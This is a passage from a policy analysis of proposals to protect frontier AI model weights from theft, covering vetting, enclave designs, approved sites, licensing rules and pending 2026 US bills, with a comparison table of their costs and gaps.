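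Secret vetting also threatens civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 only pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC's criticism concerns the government's use of AI in general, but vetting raises a similar problem because an engineer could lose access over a false report that she is not allowed to see. Prosecutors have accused innocent people before, as in the trade-secrets case against Guoqing Cao and Shuyu Li, which they later dropped.

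The best reply is that only willing companies take part, and that vetting could be limited to a few jobs. Voluntary participation protects the company's freedom more than the engineer's, since she may have to accept vetting to keep her job. An appeal to an independent reviewer with clearance to see the evidence would protect her better. If the company excludes someone on a federal recommendation, it might still have to defend that decision in a discrimination case, because NSPM-11 does not require it to exclude anyone.

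### Designs in which almost nobody can copy the weights

RAND and the SL5 task force focus more on the computers, for example through the weight enclaves and egress limits described earlier. Cloud providers already offer some of the parts this requires, including hosts that their own staff cannot log in to.

This is the only proposal of the six that works much the same way against a citizen, a foreigner, a stolen login and a hijacked AI agent, and it does not depend on judging anyone's loyalty correctly. But a few people, such as those who write or approve the enclave's code, would still have a lot of power, and someone with access to the machine might defeat its hardware protections. The proposal also does little to prevent distillation or to protect techniques that researchers know.

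The arithmetic strongly supports short access lists and egress limits, and NCC Group reviewed Amazon's design favourably. However, SL5 is still a draft, and Anthropic's isolated systems were still prototypes in October.

Whether isolation is worthwhile depends largely on how much it would slow research. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals and isolation slows its research by 10 percent. The company would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year, while a theft would erase its six-month lead. Considering only the lost lead, isolation is worthwhile if it prevents thefts that would otherwise have at least a 20 percent chance of happening each year (1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2). If the slowdown were 2 percent, the threshold would be 4 percent. The calculation leaves out the harm that criminals or a hostile army could do with a stolen model, which would justify isolation at much lower odds.

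Researchers may object that they cannot do their jobs through a restricted interface. Supporters can reply that most researchers need the results of running the model rather than the weight file. This reply is weakest for researchers who study a model's internal calculations, because their results can contain a great deal of data and their code changes constantly.

### Approved countries and sites

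The remaining proposal is to allow weights only in approved countries or data centres. BIS's 2025 rule took this approach for exports, with security conditions for each site. For the government's own work, NSPM-11 ordered a roadmap within 90 days for computing facilities with "high security requirements", but it does not require companies to move their models there.

An approved-site rule is the most direct defence against a host government that controls the building, because no access list can keep that government out. The rule also gives inspectors specific sites to visit. On its own, it would have stopped none of the five insider cases, and attackers can exploit software flaws from any country.

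The drawbacks of requiring models to stay in the United States depend on what the rule covers. Customers abroad could still query the models, with little added delay. Singapore is about 15,500 kilometres from Virginia, and light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip adds at least about 0.16 seconds to an answer that takes several seconds to generate. The larger drawbacks are losing access to electricity and chips abroad, losing customers who want local hosting, and relying on fewer sites.

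The main objection to restricting where servers sit is that people can misuse a remote login wherever the server is. Supporters can accept this and still defend a narrower rule that lets a company keep encrypted copies in most countries but decrypt the weights only at approved sites. This rule would still address the risks that depend on location.

### The autumn bills and the people they would add

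In the autumn, lawmakers focused mainly on how the government should evaluate and release models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

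The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Its sponsors' outline also includes incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes another bill, the American AI Security Act of 18 September, which would require developers to give the NSA full access to evaluate powerful models before release.

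Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. External audits could make models safer, but they would also give more outsiders access to unreleased models. The Mythos Preview incident showed that evaluators can be a weak point in security. Evaluators should meet the same vetting and login requirements as employees who do similar tests, and most would not need to hold the weights.

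Some bills deal with weight security more directly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, says an earlier version of the bill counted unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" even if no harm followed. If developers had to report such incidents, officials would start to learn how often each route to theft is used, which no existing source shows. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require studies of weight and data-centre security, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains.

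State and foreign lawmakers have also treated weight security mainly as a question of access. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the frameworks it examined require security measures such as protecting weights against unauthorised access. Such a duty covers hackers and dishonest citizens as well as foreign employees, but it lets the company decide who is authorised.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the required safeguards depend on how dangerous a model is. Federal agencies would set hazard levels, as they do for nuclear facilities. This approach could fit well with Just Security's tiers, because a company could reserve its strictest vetting for people who can copy its most dangerous models.

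None of the six proposals for protecting weights guards against distillation, because the attacker only needs to query the model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a separate bill from October would have NIST, the government's standards institute, work on distillation.

### Where the proposals help or obstruct each other

The table compares the proposals as each would work alone. The judgements assume that companies carry them out competently.

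| Proposal | Routes it closes | Routes it leaves open | Evidence for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign staff | Known foreign employees | Citizens, false identities, hacking | Higher average spying rate among the foreign-born, from broad data | Loss of researchers |
| Listed control with licences | Open sale or transfer abroad, unlicensed foreign staff | Citizens, licensed insiders, hacking | Decades of licensing, but few checks on results | Waits of about two months |
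| Tiered vetting | Some insiders with risky ties or debts | Well-trained agents, hacking, seizure | Contacts test would have flagged three naturalised spies, in the State Department's view | False alarms and loss of privacy |
| Federal vetting help | Some agents known to intelligence services | Unknown agents, hacking, seizure | Plausible, but little record at AI companies | Secret decisions that are hard to contest |
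| Designs that prevent copying | Most lone insiders, stolen logins and hijacked AI agents | Hardware attacks, flaws in approved code, leaked techniques | Strong arithmetic, working cloud controls, early prototypes | Slower research |
| Approved sites | Seizure or tampering by a hostile host government | Remote insiders, hacking | Laboratory attacks on hardware, past seizures of other data | Less capacity and fewer backup sites |

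The technical designs make several of the other proposals easier to carry out. If only 50 people can copy the weights, a company can vet all of them strictly, federal agencies have fewer files to read, and any licence rule affects perhaps 20 people. Vetting also addresses a weakness of the technical designs, which rely heavily on whoever approves the enclave's code. Approved sites would make it harder for a host government to attack the hardware.

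A ban on foreign staff fits badly with the other proposals. If it covered use of the models, it would shut foreign researchers out of the interface that lets them work without copying the weights. The ban would also remove much of the reason for federal help with vetting, which, according to Just Security, could let foreign staff keep contributing.

Strict nationality rules could also leave a company short of security staff. Keeping two qualified people on duty at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks. Providing this cover in four specialities, such as storage, encryption keys, networks and login systems, would take about 36 people. A company with 50 people on its access list would have enough, but if 20 of them were foreigners and lost access, it would be about six people short.

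Licensing could cause a similar shortage, at least temporarily. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading of the June letter, companies could need licences for foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure, including those who patch servers and investigate break-ins. If a company found an intruder near its weights and wanted help from a foreign specialist who had no licence, she would wait 62 days for one at the 2025 average. In the earlier egress example, the thief who shrank the file to a quarter of its size would need only 50 days to copy it.

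BIS could avoid this by letting companies get licenses for security staff in advance, or by exempting emergency work supervised by a qualified colleague. A company could also give the specialist logs and encrypted disks to examine without releasing the weights to her. But she might need to see the weights in use to find out what the intruder had done, and an exemption loose enough to allow that would be attractive to a spy on the security team.
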